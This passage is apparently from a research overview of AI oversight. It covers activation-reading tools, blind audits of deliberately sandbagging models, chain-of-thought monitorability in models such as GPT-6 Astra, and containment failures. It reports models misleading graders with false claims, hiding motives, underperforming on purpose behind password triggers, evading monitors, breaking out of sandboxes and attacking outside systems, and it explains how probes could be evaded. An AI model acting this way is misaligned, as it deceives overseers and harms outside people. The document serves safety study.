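Oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training, and distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words. If an oracle answers that a model doesn't think it is in a test, the activations may still contain that belief and the oracle may be unable to report it.

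### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dropped the question. Their tool from Anthropic has the same overall plan as a sparse autoencoder, but has a passage of English in the middle instead of a list of features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single list of activations *h* and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces the average squared error between *h* and the rebuilt list *ĥ*, and the researchers report the result as

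fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²)/(average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean of all the activation lists. The fraction is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 if it rebuilds every list exactly.

The researchers first train the two copies on summaries of the text the model has read so far. This brings the fraction of variation explained to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best descriptions therefore leave about a fifth unexplained.

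This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, since the two copies could get the same score with a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score rose. To look for a code in the finished tool, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered text, so most of the information it used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

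However, the verbalizer's descriptions contain invented details at a substantial rate, and further training doesn't reduce it. For example, its description of a passage about Korean historical records included a reference to a particular chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme are more often right than claims about names and quotations, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But these patterns come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. There is no such record of what the model believed or intended, so nobody knows whether the descriptions contain invented motives more or less often than invented details about the input.

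A more direct test is to change a description and see whether the model changes with it. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a couplet, and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break, before it had begun the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at that one token. In about half of the attempts, the model changed its rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house". The description had evidently captured something the model used to plan the line, though the other half of the attempts suggest that it hadn't captured everything.

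Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their verbalizers to answer questions, turning them into oracles. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find these fabrications harder to spot than the verbalizer's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around.

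A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out individual concepts at a model's intermediate layers. It is built by calculating how small changes in activations affect later ones and averaging the results over many positions in text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor results and filters out spurious words. This version was better at showing the intermediate results models used in their reasoning. It still applies the same simple map to every input at a given layer, so it could misread anything a model represents in an unusual way.

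### When the activations and the text disagree

Translations of a model's internal activity are most useful to an overseer when compared with what the model wrote. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code-running tool, which the tester had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Someone reading the transcript couldn't tell whether the model had misread the result, distrusted it or decided to hide it.

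The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then relied on its own answer. Circuit tracing supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. Deception also appeared in the translations, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but the circuit evidence only shows where 491 likely came from, not what the model intended.

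In a training transcript that looks worse, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro (a shortcut that stands for a longer piece of code) even though the task forbade them. It also added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". A monitor could see from the script that the line was false. The translated activations also gave a motive, describing the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

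Nobody can look up a model's motive, so the researchers tested a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, which did appear in the translations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation for one token and added the resulting difference to the activations there. The model then gave odd numbers far more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This shows that a translation can contain a reason the model doesn't write down. But this reason was in the prompt, which makes it easier to find than one a model came up with itself.

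The largest comparison examined whether Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested. For each transcript, the researchers translated the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens into written descriptions and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and the users in both were designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers also had the prompts for 11 evaluations rewritten to look more realistic, and the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11.

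These rates are useful for comparing one test with another, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model estimates a 20% chance of being in a test. Activations also don't always reveal more than the text. One evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, after it learns that he is having an affair. The model wrote about being tested more often than the translations of its activations showed, so an overseer who read the translations instead of the written reasoning would have done worse. The translations covered only fifty tokens of a response that runs to thousands, which might explain some of the misses, but the researchers found nothing even at tokens right beside an explicit remark about testing.

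### Blind audits

To measure how often such tools catch a hidden aim, researchers need models whose aims they know but the investigators using the tools don't. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the model with the planted aim that Lindsey and colleagues later studied for this kind of test. Its training text included invented research papers about 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases.

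Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three with access to its internals and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer would, did not. Access to the internals may not explain the difference. One successful team worked without sparse autoencoders and got the model to reveal its aim by starting a private planning note in the model's voice and letting the model finish it.

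Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later compared kinds of access by giving an AI auditor different sets of tools for the same job. Auditors with the verbalizer found the root cause even without any training data, which auditors with earlier tools hadn't reliably done. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any combination. Auditors who could search only the early training text did well without the verbalizer, because they found the invented papers almost at once. The verbalizer therefore seems most valuable to someone who has the model but not its training data, which could include an outside tester. But the verbalizer had two advantages in this test. It started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already carried some trace of the papers, and the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read. Verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned some of the biases but not the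 idea that connected them.

The *Auditing Games* study was a harsher test because one team was trying to make the other fail. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, of which only Cedar and Oak were sandbagging. The red team had trained both to imitate a real, much weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Cedar's password was a string of otherwise unused tokens. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. A blue team of similar size had 160 hours of work to decide which models were sandbagging.

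The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In a second round, it had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models, and it got two right. Random guessing would get two and a half right on average. Across the game and the analysis afterwards, the two teams studied ten methods.

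| What the investigator needs | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Reading transcripts, often with AI help | Missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Prompts and outputs | Trying prompts that might raise performance | Unreliable, with some innocent models improving more than Cedar |
| Prompts and outputs | Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | No use |
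| Activations | Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Activations | Probes for sandbagging | About as good as the deception probes |
| Activations | Adding noise inside the model | Ambiguous |
| Activations | Sparse autoencoders | Some suspicious features, of uncertain value |
| Retraining | One correct solution to the same kind of task | Restored the full ability of both sandbaggers |
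| Retraining | A correct solution to a different kind of task | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Retraining | Training the model not to refuse | No use |

Relying on the deception probes would have somewhat improved the blue team's first verdict, but the team didn't trust them enough. The team had seen the probes respond to double negatives and couldn't confirm that high scores on Cedar meant deception. Investigators can easily overrule a warning they can't justify, especially when the transcripts look clean.

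Retraining on a single solution was the most useful method. Cedar's scores jumped on the tasks where it had been holding back, and the blue team correctly changed its mind about Cedar. The team also cleared Maple, but it withdrew its correct verdict on Oak because it had run out of time to try the method on hacking challenges. The researchers later found that the method would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. The method can also produce false alarms, because one worked example can teach an innocent model something. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can accept these false alarms, because the training brings out the ability either way.

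Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, can't provide a detection rate. Their sandbagging models had also learned the behavior directly, without having to reason about it, so their text contained no scheming. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its chain of thought, or might resist the retraining that worked on Cedar.

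### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. That goal had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic science on how models think and generalize (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier.

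One reason Lindsey gives for monitoring activations directly is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes this monitoring more urgent. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and the transcript may not show this.

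Anthropic already uses translation tools as the basis of monitors that run on its models in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the published results. A verbalizer whose output includes made-up details can still help an investigator who treats each description as a lead and checks it some other way, as Anthropic did with the rigged tool. Relying on the same tool alone to determine whether to stop an agent is much harder, because there may be no time to check anything, and at the scale of a production service even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones.

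### Training against the tools

A developer with a working deception detector will be tempted to train on it, lowering a model's reward whenever its activations look deceptive. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, presents this as an opportunity. If detectors stay accurate under adversarial pressure, they could become "active instruments for producing alignment". Otherwise, the result could resemble that of Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model's written reasoning and found that it kept cheating without revealing it there.

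The formula for a probe shows how little a model might have to change to lower the probe's score. Suppose the total *w*·*h* + *b* is 2, so the probe gives an 88% chance of deception. To get down to 12%, the activations have to shift along the direction *w* until the total is −2. If the activations are a list of 4,000 numbers, the model can still carry the same information as before in the other 3,999 directions. Training might remove the deception or only move it into directions the probe doesn't measure, and the probe's score would be the same in both cases.

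Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bailey and others as evidence that training can hide things from detectors that read activations. For that reason, and to model a developer who keeps such detectors out of training, they barred their red team from using this kind of training. The red team still hindered the probes with double negatives, which it had guessed would work. Bailey and others showed that evasion through training is possible. How much pressure it would take in a leading model, and whether a developer would notice, are separate questions.

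Activations have one advantage over text. A model can leave a fact out of its written reasoning if it doesn't need to write it down, but it can't act on the fact without representing it in its activations. If the model changes and represents the fact differently, researchers may find it again by training a new probe or verbalizer on the changed model, provided they still have reliable examples to train on, which were already doubtful for deception.

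Translators could also deteriorate on their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code between the two copies in theirs, but they expect one would probably emerge if they trained the copies hard enough.

Developers can avoid the most direct pressure on models to hide their internal activity by using the tools only for testing. Anthropic, for example, subtracted the direction for test recognition from Sonnet 4.5 while running the model, and did not reward the model for hiding it. But a weaker pressure remains, because a developer whose detector raises an alarm will presumably change the training, try again, and release the first version that passes. That version may be honest, or it may have passed only because the detector couldn't read it.

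## Whether the two facts together help or harm oversight

A model's written reasoning can look clean even when something is wrong, just as a detector can miss what it is meant to find. How much this matters depends on what else an overseer can check. Some researchers think readable text largely makes up for unreadable weights. Others think it does so only for a while, or that it does harm by making people too confident. Another view is that neither fact matters much as long as developers can test and contain what a model does.

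### Reading the text instead of the weights

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. A model has to write out its reasoning to do anything complicated enough to be very dangerous.
2. Training gives the model no reason to keep bad intentions out of that text.
3. A person or another model reads the text and acts on it.

If all three are true, people can oversee the most dangerous things a model does without understanding its weights.

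Pachocki calls reading the chain of thought OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. He argues that if developers reward a model's results without rewarding or penalizing its written reasoning, they can monitor exactly the part of its ability that comes from that reasoning. He accepts that this doesn't cover bad tendencies a model can act on without writing. Korbak and colleagues claim less, writing that this kind of monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, "allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed". They recommend using it alongside existing methods.

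OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains some good evidence for the first premise. OpenAI had Astra do programming jobs while secretly solving hard maths problems and hiding the answers in its code. Astra solved the problems, which needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

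That monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, which made its job easier. Solving a maths problem also takes reasoning from start to finish, while a harmful plan might need only a sentence or two of incriminating reasoning. The experiment shows that Astra can't easily hide long reasoning, but not that serious harm always requires long incriminating reasoning.

The other premises are weaker. Flawed rewards, penalties on reasoning text and training on answers can all teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. And when the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reading their reasoning.

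Whether the text "makes up for" opaque weights also depends on what it is compared with. Readable text is a large gain over silent reasoning in a model with the same opaque weights. Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation of the breach, wrote that the investigators had relied heavily on the chain of thought and that silent reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. But the text is a poor substitute for weights that people could read, since no amount of it can rule out a hidden trigger that hasn't fired yet.

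### Help that may not last

Many people who accept the optimistic argument for today's models expect its first premise to become false. UK AISI has published two studies of this, one based on expert judgement and one on measurements.

For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities. They looked at five sources of evidence about what a model is doing.

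| Source of evidence | Assessment in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model behaviour | A minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but models increasingly recognize tests and adjust to them |
| Chain of thought | The most informative source, and under significant pressure |
| Activations and circuits | A promising backstop, with simple probes entering production, but not yet mature enough to replace the text |
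| Memory | Readable while models store memories as text, but future models might store them as numbers or keep changing their weights during use |
| Honesty training | Promising but early, with doubts about whether the honesty carries over to real use |

Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways these sources could get worse and rated each for severity and likelihood. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance of that much damage before AI fully automates AI research. They concluded that current oversight will probably erode unless somebody intervenes effectively, and that no new method is ready to replace it. These are judgements, and the experts disagreed on some of the most important points, including whether models that reason silently will replace those that reason in text. According to AISI's summary of the study, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing techniques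 largely work well on today's systems, but some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

UK AISI then began tracking them. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model UK AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. UK AISI's test before Astra's release, which OpenAI published in the system card, had given 31 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warned then that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

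Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although this remained difficult over tens of thousands of words. In the September test, Astra followed such constraints in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both studies gave the models explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that the December report has no data on how often models do this in real use. Models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored. In simulated tests, recent models evaded monitors that check only actions more often than earlier models did, though the monitors still caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complex actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

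Pachocki adds a cause unrelated to models becoming cleverer. The first reasoning models thought privately and then answered, but today's agents mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other agents. Developers have to supervise many of those messages in training, which is blurring the line between text they grade and text they leave alone.

Readable reasoning is still useful now, but how much this temporary benefit is worth depends on what people do with it while it lasts. If developers only use it to catch and fix individual incidents, most of the benefit ends when the text stops being informative. They could also use it to learn which alignment methods still work in unfamiliar situations, and that knowledge could be useful for longer. Pachocki thinks the ability to check alignment methods is currently arguably more important than the methods themselves, because nobody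 has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training. On that view, losing the text would set back alignment research as well as oversight.

Even then, lessons from readable models may not carry over to later ones. A developer who found that a training method produced honest behaviour in a model like Sol would still have to check that the method works in a successor that writes out less of its reasoning.

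### Two monitors and the cases they both miss

As the reasoning text becomes less informative, other tools might make up for some of the loss. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same cases as the text monitor.

Suppose a company's agents commit 100 acts of serious misconduct. A monitor that reads their text misses 20, a monitor that reads their activations misses 30, and the company investigates if either raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, the activation monitor misses 30% of the 20 acts that the text monitor missed, so only 6 escape both. But if the activation monitor misses all 20 of those acts, the company catches no more than it would with the text monitor alone.

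Now suppose models write less about what they are doing, so the text monitor misses 60 acts. Then 18 acts escape both monitors if their errors are independent, and 30 if their errors overlap as much as possible.

In between, the share that escapes is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

where *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The table includes a moderate correlation of 0.3.

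| Acts that escape both monitors, out of 100 | Text monitor misses 20 | Text monitor misses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6 | 18 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | about 11 | about 25 |
| As much overlap as possible | 20 | 30 |

No more than 30 acts can escape however bad the text monitor becomes, because the activation monitor catches the rest. But that is five times the 6 that a company would have expected if it had assumed that the two monitors failed independently. If their misses overlap fully, the weaker text monitor no longer catches anything that the activation monitor misses, so the company in effect has one monitor.

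There are reasons to expect the two monitors to miss some of the same acts. An activation monitor usually learns from labelled examples, and misconduct is easiest to label when the model has written down what it was doing. A monitor trained on those examples may do worst on the cases where the model wrote nothing, which are the ones the company needs it for. Tools that translate activations into words can also infer their output from the surrounding text, and would then share the text monitor's mistakes. Each monitor could instead be better at catching the acts the other misses, in which case fewer than 6 acts would escape. To find out, a company has to test both monitors on the same known cases, including some that neither monitor helped to find.

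Anthropic already runs activation-based monitors, though not as a primary line of defence. Pachocki sees great value in combining the two approaches, for example by training monitors that have direct access to a model's internals. Readable text could also help developers check the output of activation tools. If so, they should build and test those tools while the text is still informative.

### Trusting clean text too much

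The most pessimistic argument is that readable reasoning could do more harm than good. If people trust a model more than they should because its reasoning looks innocent, they will give it more access and put less effort into oversight methods that don't rely on the text. By the time the text stops being informative, they will have more powerful models and no other method ready to replace it.

Brodsky's report and the jury of AI judges provide good evidence that innocent-looking text can mislead an AI monitor. It is harder to show that readable reasoning has delayed better methods. According to the technology news site The Stack, Korbak wrote after Astra's release that chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of OpenAI's strategy and "has no good substitute now". OpenAI may lack a substitute because it neglected the alternatives or because they are difficult to develop. Researchers spent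 years trying to understand the inside of neural networks before reasoning models existed, and they didn't produce a substitute either.

Even if people trust the text too much, readable reasoning does net harm only if that misplaced trust causes more harm than the monitors prevent. Nobody has measured either quantity. The case for net harm is strongest for decisions that rely on *not* finding anything, such as whether to release a model. It is weak for monitoring an agent at work, where reasoning that openly reveals misbehavior is useful no matter how many other agents misbehave without revealing it.

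Developers can also guard against false confidence by measuring monitorability, which is how OpenAI discovered that Astra's had declined. But a model might distort the measurement. On impossible programming tasks, a monitor reading Astra's text caught less of its cheating when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. The same instructions barely changed the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. A misaligned model with as much control over its monitorability as Astra could write openly when it recognized a monitorability test and say less elsewhere, and its developer would conclude that the monitors worked.

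### Better behaved and harder to read

Astra is a useful test case because OpenAI published results on both its alignment and its monitorability. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the alignment tests in the system card. One of these tests comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
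| Tries to get around a safety reviewer that has blocked its command | 5% | 0% | Actions |
| Works around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% | Actions |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | Actions |
| Falsifies data labels (Apollo) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs | Actions |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags | A monitor that judges the reasoning |

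These are large improvements. OpenAI built the tests with the safety reviewer and the warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them. But the same document reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, which makes some of the good results less convincing.

The effect is most direct in the simulated coding tasks, where OpenAI used a monitor to identify misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that it wrote less about its misbehaviour. If every flag was correct and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious acts, Sol committed about 91. Astra would have committed as many if the monitor caught only 37% of its acts. Such a large drop in the catch rate seems unlikely, because serious acts such as deleting data or switching off monitoring tend to leave other traces, but a smaller drop could account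 for part of the improvement.

Tests that count actions don't have this problem, but they only show what Astra did in the test, while a developer wants to know what it will do elsewhere. The chain of thought is the main place to look for signs that a model behaved well only because it had noticed the test. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the maximum setting. Partly because of this and partly because it had so little time, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

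OpenAI tried to deal with this in the coding simulation by leaving out tasks where either model had written that it might be in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so those tasks can't explain the whole difference. But a model that can do more reasoning without writing it down may also recognize more tests without mentioning them, and the filter doesn't remove those cases.

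The loss of monitorability matters most when a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI instructed both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from about 85% to 69%. When the instructions also said to avoid detection, a monitor reading the text flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens any finding that Astra *can't* do something dangerous, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a real mistake.

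UK AISI's tests of Astra show that behaviour alone can still reveal problems. UK AISI gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, sometimes inventing false identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour. The testers wouldn't have known to consider this effect if Astra had stopped writing about the possibility.

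### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responds that its findings on monitorability are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It argues that without such an instruction, Astra is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, and that this made the company confident enough to release Astra.

This is partly right. A model that can hide things when told to is less worrying than one that hides them unprompted. OpenAI reports that a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of Astra's sabotage attempts in one set of tests, and that a monitor reading only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. It has also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, by customers as well as staff.

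But OpenAI also found a decline when it told the model nothing about monitors. A monitor reading the text did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and so did a monitor that saw everything. This was mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar, longer lengths, but in two it didn't. One of these involved destructive actions. In the other, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A monitor can't rely on getting more text in such cases, because the text it has gives a different reason.

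In an experiment that falls between the two conditions, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a planted target and measured how often a monitor that read only its text detected the attack. The monitor normally detected every attack. When Astra was given a message that disclosed the monitor's presence but didn't ask it to hide anything, it wrote much less, and the monitor detected substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its text still detected every attack. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use and says so publicly, so later models will probably have this information without being given such a message. The condition with the message may therefore be closer to real use than the one without it.

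The reply is also partly circular, because OpenAI accepts lower monitorability on the grounds that Astra is better aligned, but some of the evidence for that comes from monitoring it. The results based on Astra's actions partly avoid this problem, and they are good enough that Astra probably does behave better than Sol in the kinds of situation OpenAI tested. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so in other situations. OpenAI moved towards this position six days after the release, when it revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

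Astra's results don't show that better alignment causes lower monitorability, because both changes came with a more capable model. OpenAI is quite confident that the new architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its text, though outsiders can't check this.

### Testing and containing what models do

If the reasoning becomes hard to read, overseers can still watch what models do. A model can cause harm only by acting, whether it sends a message, runs a command or gives bad advice. If developers can test how it acts and block or undo dangerous actions, they may not need to know what it was thinking. Banks, for instance, require a second signature on large transfers, whatever the employee's intentions.

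OpenAI's tests support this for the most blatant harms, since highly destructive actions were usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about how far the approach extends. AISI describes safeguards that go beyond monitoring, such as blocking a suspicious output, rolling back its effects or having the model try again. Unless these safeguards are enough to rely on while a model is in use, developers need stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned.

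Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. Pachocki describes models as becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, which is a reason to take this objection seriously because a sandbox is itself a computer system. In *Suspicious Minds*, written with Cullen O'Keefe, Winter (2026) lists several containment failures from 2026 besides the one at OpenAI. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked multiple companies, and Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and submitted a false tip to a real police department.

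In August, UK AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI specializes in this problem, and it evidently didn't think tighter containment alone was enough.

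Containment also does little about harms that look like ordinary work. If an agent doing safety research deliberately ignores a flaw, it crosses no boundary that a sandbox could enforce. Independently checking all of its work might reveal the flaw, but would cancel out much of what the company saved by using the agent. And the more a company wants an agent to do, the more access it has to give it. Opacity therefore matters a great deal when only the motive distinguishes sabotage from a mistake, and less when harmful actions are easy to recognize and reverse.

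An AI agent's motives also matter after it has caused harm. Winter and O'Keefe argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI. Containing an agent limits the damage, but it doesn't help a court or regulator determine whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them, or what its developer could have known.

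### Who has to report, and who may read

So far, institutions have mostly responded by asking developers to measure monitorability and report the results. Korbak and colleagues made this request in 2025, with signatories from several leading companies. The Frontier Model Forum's brief shows that the industry recognizes the problem, but it doesn't bind anyone to a particular level of monitorability.

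In the public record described here, OpenAI has gone furthest on monitorability. In its November study, it calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It published Astra's monitorability and controllability results although they were unflattering. In the system card, it promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalizes. It gives no figure for that limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it.

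Constantin explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the reporting requested in the 2025 paper into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises such models. A regulator that receives these filings can compare a developer's successive models and ask about a sudden change. But a filing is the developer's own account, and it isn't much use for comparing companies unless they run the same tests with the same monitors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so it may be too early to write one test into law.

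Beyond reporting, Pachocki argues that companies' voluntary commitments should become widely mandated safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This is a notable admission from the chief scientist of OpenAI, which is still scaling, though it commits the company to nothing specific.

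Any outside auditor would need to read the raw reasoning, and developers decide who can. OpenAI's customers see only summaries. UK AISI read Astra's raw reasoning before release and found it compressed but generally understandable, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often Astra wrote about being tested. METR was able to read the Hugging Face agents' raw text only after a serious incident.

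Publishing the raw text would bring back the problems that led OpenAI to hide it. Giving access to a limited number of auditors avoids most of those problems, provided that the developer can't choose only friendly auditors or withdraw access after a critical report.

Summaries are a poor alternative for anyone else who wants to monitor a model, because they leave things out and may be missing altogether. UK AISI used the same interface as OpenAI's customers and found that up to 80% of summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A company that built its own monitor on those summaries would have had only the agent's actions to check for much of the work.
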